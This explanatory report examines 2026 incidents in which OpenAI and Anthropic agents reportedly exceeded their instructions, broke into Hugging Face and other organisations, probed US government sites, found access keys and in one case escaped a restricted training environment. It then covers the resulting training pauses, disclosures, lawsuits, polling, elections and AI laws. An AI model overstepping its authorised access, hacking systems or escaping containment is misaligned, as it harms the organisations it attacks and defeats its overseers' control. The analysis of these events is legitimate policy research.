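More disclosures followed in the autumn. On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), the agents had copied public financial information to another site and found access keys belonging to the Department of Education, but had obtained no non-public information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions across the industry, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

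| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | When the developer made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Claude model in the fourth break-in | January | August | September |
| OpenAI agents on federal websites | Summer | Not given | 25 September |

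OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first warning signs. Anthropic took a week to find, check and publish its first three cases, but the public learned of the January break-in about eight months after it happened. Both companies disclosed break-ins soon after confirming them, as far as their own accounts show. The disclosures were late mainly because the companies had not investigated sooner.

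Anthropic's first disclosure deserves more credit than OpenAI's in one respect. Hugging Face had already gone public and reported the crime, so OpenAI risked exposure if it kept quiet. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have hidden the break-ins for longer. But it might not have searched its records without OpenAI's announcement.

Speed also made Anthropic's first account less reliable. The company says its wish to publish quickly limited its analysis, and closer analysis did not support its explanation of the models' behaviour. Cruise's fault was worse, because it left out something its staff already knew. But a developer that publishes within a week has a strong incentive to choose the explanation that makes its product look safest, and few outsiders have the records to contradict it.

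### What the companies stopped, and for how long

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. A model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
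| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | From 23 July, resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning for unreleased models | Several weeks, mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

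All of these pauses were partial. Fortune reported that in August OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers. Anthropic, which Nolan (2026) describes as the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause, continued most of its other work.

OpenAI's September pause was wider than the one in August. It followed a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It then used teams of agents to attack its own defences, fixed the weaknesses they found and cut off internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not tell the public until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)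 reports.

By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside evaluators, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

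OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, which is short compared with the years Germany took to close its reactors but long in a close race. If the leading American developer is at most two months ahead, as Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, a complete 25-day stop would erase at least two-fifths of its lead. The actual loss must have been smaller, because much of the work continued.

Some disadvantages remain after training resumes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A competitor that skips this monitoring can use that computing power to improve its models.

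### Did public pressure cause the pauses?

Security needs explain much of what the companies did. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research systems. Any company would have stopped to regain control, even if no customer or politician found out. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. That would have required tighter security even without the Hugging Face attack.

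The dates also suggest that public anger was not the immediate cause. OpenAI shut down a service used for training on 20 July, the day before it told the public about its role in the attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests a week before its announcement. OpenAI's September pause also appears to have begun before its disclosure about government websites, although news of the pause came hours after the disclosure and made it look like a response. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause lasted 11 days. Counting back from 1 October puts its start on 20 September, the date of the escape and five days before the disclosure.

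Some of Anthropic's changes began even earlier, so they cannot have been a response to the summer's headlines. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of this effort to early April, three months before the Hugging Face attack. Also in April, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them.

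Managers may still have acted because they expected public anger, as the pulp mill managers did, and they had good reason to expect it. Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate when OpenAI announced its August pause, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), and both the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened inquiries. This pressure could have made the pauses longer or encouraged the companies to announce them. In their August accounts, the companies gave only safety and security reasons, but a company gains little by admitting that it gave in to pressure.

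Pressure also came from inside Anthropic, where many staff and some senior leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for greater coordination on the speed of development. Amodei says caution can also help with recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice only because they want the job, which would lead competitors to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

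Outside pressure probably affected evaluators' access more than it affected training. On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Under one of them, Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements still fall short of the access Altman promised.

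ITPro attributes OpenAI's agreements to political pressure because the company said they also helped it meet its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence. That reading is reasonable, though OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it signed those agreements. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law by failing to secure its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as saying that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls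 risky.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes its allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on this. If the allegation is true, OpenAI repeated part of Cruise's mistake by publishing a detailed account of its worst incident while withholding information about others from the officials investigating them.

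OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had found. The legal spillover has so far been small, since California did not sue Anthropic over its four break-ins. OpenAI's agents were involved in many more known incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face was more extensive than anything Anthropic reported. Anthropic's openness may also have helped it avoid a lawsuit, but the two cases differ too much to tell how much.

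The lawsuit came too late to cause the summer and autumn pauses. It could affect later ones, because a court order would bind OpenAI even when stopping was inconvenient. But the case may take years, and a California judge has no power over a developer in China.

### Customers and investors

There is little sign that the break-ins cost either company money. OpenAI's reported revenue and the valuation it discussed with investors both rose in the same months. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing in the third quarter, when it disclosed all four of its break-ins, and its record share sale followed in November. Both companies might have done better without the incidents, and contracts that customers signed before July would hide some of the damage.

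Customers had several reasons to stay. The OpenAI attack did not affect customer data or interrupt its products, and the agents were running without the safeguards in customers' versions. In a repeat of the test, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that ordinary users faced much less danger than the headlines implied.

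After the Pentagon dispute, people could switch to a competitor that had taken a different position. In the summer, customers who lost trust in OpenAI had no obviously safer alternative, because Anthropic had disclosed break-ins of its own. They could either use a developer with similar problems or give up the technology.

### Why the companies wanted to slow down together

Anthropic distinguishes a slowdown within one company, which that company can decide on for itself, from a slowdown across the whole field. For a field-wide slowdown, Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" involving both industry and government. It would need to be lawful because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break competition rules. It would need to be verifiable because, as in the example of the two firms, each company may prefer that everyone be cautious but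 gain by racing in secret.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei argued that the industry should slow down to give safety work time to catch up. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he said Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic presented this essay as "Part Two" of the first (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

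Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On these figures, an American company that stops alone for six weeks may lose its place to another. If all the American companies do the same, they keep their order and stay ahead of China. A joint stop of a year could erase their whole lead over China, which is one reason he opposes halting development altogether.

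Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is willing to accept a delay at least four times as long if its competitors must accept it too.

OpenAI made a similar argument on the same day. It had paused training even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman proposed common limits on capability that a company could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They left open who would enforce the limits.

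The limits would also need a common measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

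The American government would have to support any binding slowdown, and President Trump opposed one. In September he said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop its progress.

### Self-interest and proof

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the November announcement was marketing. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share filing that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and had listed the delay as a business risk. Eleven days after its shares began trading, it presented the same delay as evidence of responsible leadership. Anthropic had also released new models on 9 November, shortly before the listing, so the delay affected a future product, not the ones it was already selling.

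The filing also supports Anthropic, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something in its schedule. The filing shows that the company had decided on the delay before it could use the announcement to impress the public. It is still unclear how much the delay set the company back, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule.

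Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because Anthropic was joining a group of stock indexes at that day's close, and funds that track them had to buy the shares. At most, the rise suggests that investors did not think the delay would do much damage.

A joint slowdown could also benefit the leading developers by preserving their lead over smaller ones and making newcomers pay for the same safeguards. Their warnings could still be true, since a rule can protect both the public and the companies that asked for it. Whether the companies accept terms that hurt them is a better test of their sincerity than whether they benefit. OpenAI's weaker version of the evaluator pledge counts against it on that test.

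Even if Anthropic keeps to its schedule, a delay of this size would not slow it to last year's pace. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work. If Anthropic stopped all research for six weeks but worked at double speed for the other 46, it would make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. The actual delay affects only one stage of training.

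## American opinion of AI, and what it changed in elections and law

No voter could order OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training in 2026, but voters choose the officials who might. About half of American adults were already more worried than hopeful about AI three years before the break-ins. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has asked them since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, and The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reprints the results:

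| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the change in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made AI familiar. Concern then stayed within two points for three years, while the models improved greatly and residents began to fight data centres. This stability suggests that the backlash in early 2026 came more from people starting to act on worry they already had than from new worry. The latest survey was in late June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show any effect of the break-ins.

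Young adults were an exception, because their opinion of AI was still getting worse. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55 per cent of people under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority had been. Worry about jobs is one likely reason. Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (2026) reports that in the same survey, 71 per cent of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, while 5 per cent expected it to increase them.

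Alberto cites a Pew study from April 2025 in which 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Experts and the public were similarly divided over genetically modified crops, and European shoppers still rejected them, so reassurance from experts may not help AI developers much either.

### What a middle answer does to a poll

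Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while a survey of a random sample found 3 per cent.

All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the answer choices. Pew and Gallup both included a middle answer, and only 9 per cent of respondents in each survey gave a positive one. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, and 42 per cent said good while 57 per cent said bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

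The negative share in the Ipsos survey is only five points higher than in Pew's, but the positive share is more than four times as large. The questions differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who choose a middle answer lean towards AI when they have to pick a side. A politician who took Pew's 9 per cent as AI's total support would underestimate that support.

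Strong opinions of AI are much more one-sided than opinion overall. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent called it extremely good. People with strong views are the most likely to attend a hearing or change their vote, so this difference may matter more to an official than the overall totals.

### Opinion after the break-ins

Two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Some 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13 per cent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer.

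*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, gave people a choice of policies for AI companies. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

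The break-ins do not seem to have changed people's basic view of AI. In March, 55 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, which is within the poll's margin of error. The incidents and the executives' warnings may have had more effect on how much attention people paid to AI, since 69 per cent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

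People can tell pollsters they want a slowdown without giving anything up. Reuters/Ipsos came closer to posing a real choice when it asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries, and 73 per cent chose safety. This is evidence against the claim that fear of China makes Americans want faster development. But respondents could choose safety without accepting a Chinese lead, and their answers might change if China pulled ahead.

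It is also unclear what people want to slow down. Quinnipiac found 73 per cent of respondents at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when it asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. A government could address the worry about people using AI to do harm by restricting what customers do with a model, without delaying the next model.

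The polls also don't show that a careful developer gets much credit. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. The question covered those leaders as a group, so the result doesn't show whether people trust Anthropic's more than OpenAI's. Alberto's compilation includes ratings for individual executives. Altman's net favourability was −16 in June 2025 and −36 in a later round of polling for the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's net rating doesn't reach −35 until July 2027. Altman's personal rating isn't directly comparable to a company's, but it fell about that low more than a year earlier, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing.

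### Why disapproval often changes nothing

Many people dislike what AI does to society but like what it does for them, so they have kept using it. In the Ipsos survey, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, eight points more than said it was good for society. Gallup found that excitement about AI among Americans aged 14 to 29 fell by 14 points in a year, to 22 per cent, while they went on using it as much as before. Alberto reports that excitement fell by 18 points even among those who used it every day. If these users keep their subscriptions, a developer's investors would not notice the loss of their goodwill.

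In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people viewed AI firms negatively, but that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Both industries are still legal and profitable, though governments have taxed and restricted them heavily. This suggests that lasting unpopularity is more likely to bring limits on an industry's sales than to put it out of business.

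*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and found that people's trust in institutions did not predict whether they supported developing AI. The result may not hold today, because few respondents had used anything like ChatGPT and most had no reason to connect AI with particular companies. If it does hold, a developer could win back trust and still face a public that doesn't want the technology.

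In a trial published in March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act on them. Environmental damage scored highest, at 100 on the researchers' index. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some action as well as stated willingness, although signing a petition takes little effort.

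These results help explain why very few Americans protest about the risk to human survival, although 73 per cent worry about it. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. But the trial has no American equivalent, and Americans may react differently.

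Party politics can also weaken the effect of a majority. Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 almost no Democrats viewed them favourably, according to The Washington Times (2026), which cites the Axios Harris poll. In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Republican politicians who favour speed therefore disagree with about half of their own voters. Those voters have no obvious alternative, since 39 per cent of all adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Democrats who want regulation also doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

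Even a clear majority may not get its way. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion on 1,779 policy questions with what the government later did. Ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect once the study accounted for those of the wealthy and of organised interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most questions, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences influenced policy. AI is also unusual because industry money supported both sides.

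### AI money in the primaries

The first large group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had built a large fund to punish hostile candidates and help friendly ones in both parties. Its $125 million came from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). The group wanted one federal framework for AI instead of separate state laws.

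*Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First to back candidates who favoured regulation. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's affiliate, Public First Action. The donation is some evidence that Anthropic wants binding rules, because it paid to elect people who would impose them. But such rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the donation is consistent with self-interest.

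Their main fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He lost the Democratic primary in June. His loss does not show that voters opposed regulation, because the attacks on him were not only about his law. An early advertisement argued that the law would cost jobs, but it also falsely claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him.

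Leading the Future's victory then cost it money. Within months of the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, though they could not stop OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. In October the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. HR NEWS cites an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, which found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept argues that the industry retreated because it saw how unpopular it was. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future had another reason. It thought spending had more effect in primaries,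 where candidates are less well known.

### The elections of 3 November 2026

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several Democratic candidates had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas. Scott Wiener from California and Manny Rutinel from Colorado's 8th District, who both wrote state AI laws, will enter the House. Rutinel had made his work on AI central to his campaign.

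The most surprising result was in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republican Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who promised stronger protection for children online and phone-free schools. In the final weeks, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham by Miller and colleagues' count, or more than $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit. Her defeat shows that industry money could not save a candidate in a bad year, but not that the money or AI caused her to lose.

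Win rates are a poor measure of either group's influence. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit reported, and those backed by Public First won 10 of 17. But many of the 48 candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. Candidates also did not always side with their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed the kind of state regulation its donors opposed.

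The best evidence on voters' motives comes from a survey of more than 100,000 voters, which the polling firm SSRS carried out for the Associated Press and the main television networks. About six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Times Leader's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies*. About half said this of high prices. The networks published their own articles on these results, so several reports with similar figures are not independent evidence.

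More than half of voters considered data centres a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But voters can consider many issues major at once, and an issue changes an election only if it changes votes. Most Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted Republican. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that voters were split over which party would handle AI better. If AI had moved many votes to the Democrats, we would expect them to have had a clear lead on that question.

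Other causes explain the Democrats' win better than AI does. Prices had risen 3.7 per cent in a year, the war with Iran was unpopular, and roughly six in ten voters disapproved of President Trump. CBS News (2026) attributes the win to the economy and Trump's unpopularity. An earlier CBS News overview (2026) lists AI and data centres only as emerging issues. AI could still have decided a very close race, where a small group of voters can change the result.

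David Krueger, an AI researcher, disputes the usual account in a commentary listed under Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections*, arguing that the elections were not really about data centres and that voters want a pause on AI itself. The September polls support part of his claim, since large majorities favoured slowing down or stopping AI. But the exit poll gives little reason to think many people voted for a pause.

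Elected officials, like the pulp mill managers, may act simply because they expect trouble, even if AI did not decide votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters on AI than of the industry's spending. Brad Carson of Public First thinks the issue will force candidates of both parties to take a critical position in 2028. Both men want regulation and have an interest in making these predictions.

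### What the state laws can do

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by the elections, so the states acted first. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 applied to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the bill required these companies to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state's attorney general, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of losses above $1 billion.

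The third duty could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments bringing it closer to California's disclosure-based law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it could not have delayed any model released in 2026.

California's law, which Wiener wrote and the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine of that size would not make a developer give up its place in the race. The law could still cause a short delay if a company had not finished tests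 it had promised, and it lets officials hold the company to its written promises. Wiener's earlier, stronger bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The 2024 Colorado law associated with Rutinel dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It had almost no effect on how fast a developer could train its next model.

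Public pressure probably did not force these laws through. Legislators passed all three when few voters had heard of them, before the surge of opposition in 2026. But public support made the laws easier to defend. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, Gold reports. Opinion may have a stronger effect later, if Congress tries to replace the state laws with a weaker federal one. Blocking a bill takes far fewer votes than passing one, and members who remember the November elections may not want to be seen removing safeguards.

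### The White House accord and the President's veto

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the elections, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so an auditor's findings might persuade a company to delay a model but could not force it to.

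Public pressure plausibly contributed to the accord. It was signed nine days after the Reuters/Ipsos poll ended and close to an election in which Republicans were in trouble. But the companies had also called for oversight that month, and OpenAI had just disclosed more misbehaviour by its agents. The accord let an administration that opposed regulation respond to all of this without asking Congress for a law. There is no sign that it reassured people, as a majority still said AI was bad for society in the Ipsos survey two weeks later.

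Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and refused to slow development. Labow reports that in late September, 31 per cent of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI. He cannot run for President again, so his unpopularity on the issue gives him little reason to change course. It matters more to Republicans in Congress, who will face voters again.

Any law that delayed or stopped a developer would need Republican votes. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and Democrats have far fewer seats than that. A bill to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants, would therefore need either the President's signature or a large part of his party voting to override his veto.

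Committees can act with far less support. From January 2027 Democratic chairs can demand documents and call executives to testify without the President's agreement. Senator Ed Markey has promised so many subpoenas that the companies will need to "plant new forests". A subpoena can reveal incidents that a developer has kept to itself, though it can't halt a training run. Customers, investors and state prosecutors could then act on those incidents.

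## The demand for public consent before superintelligence

In an election, voters judge AI as one issue among many, usually after the companies have acted. Supporters of a campaign that began in October 2025 want governments to forbid superintelligence until the public has agreed to it. Developers would then need public consent before they could build it, whatever their customers and investors thought.

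### Two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control. Even then, the prohibition would end only if the project also had "strong public buy-in".

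*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else. They include Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton; Prince Harry; evangelical leaders; and five Nobel laureates. Altman and Amodei are not on the list, though in May 2023 both signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI.

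More than 15,000 people signed on the first day. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and a Future of Life Institute list of open letters appears to give 134,015. Even that is tiny compared with the American electorate, so signatures can't show what the public wants.

The signatories also leave unclear exactly what they want to prohibit. The Statement describes AI that beats all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement describes AI that does so at "most" of them, a threshold a developer might reach years earlier. And since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, a regulator would have to decide in advance which training runs might produce a prohibited system.

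### What 64 per cent wanted

The institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults shortly before the launch. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 64 per cent as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, this group includes the 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and the 34 per cent who would accept it once it was shown to be safe. Another 16 per cent were ambiguous and 16 per cent were "bought in".

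Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He apparently got that figure by subtracting from 100 the 5 per cent who wanted companies to build it as quickly as possible. But roughly another 11 per cent were content to leave it to normal business processes, and others had no clear view. The poll suggests that a majority of Americans favour waiting, but a smaller one than Tegmark claimed.

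The two conditions are linked, because scientific consensus on safety could increase public buy-in. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who was waiting for proof believed them, opposition would fall to 30 per cent. Buy-in could then reach 70 per cent at most, unless some of those who said "never" changed their minds. The Statement sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether 70 per cent would be strong enough.

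Teaching people more about AI might not increase their support. Among people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do, 72 per cent were not supportive, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored badly. But the test covered AI's ability to deceive people and resist being shut down, so it partly measured awareness of the risks. Self-described experts and people who worked in the industry were more willing to let companies proceed.

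Many respondents would also rather delegate the decision. The pollsters asked who should decide whether and how to develop such systems. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second and the companies fourth, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Someone who trusts a regulator to decide might regard its approval as sufficient buy-in.

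The organisation that paid for the poll was about to call for a prohibition, and respondents weighed lists of benefits and risks during the survey. But Quinnipiac's independent poll a year later also found a large majority in favour of slowing or stopping AI development, so the general direction of opinion is not just a product of one questionnaire.

### The declaration after New Orleans

In January 2026 about 90 political, community and religious figures met privately in New Orleans to agree on a wider set of principles. The organisers did not invite the large AI companies, according to HumanxAI's *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026). The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March.

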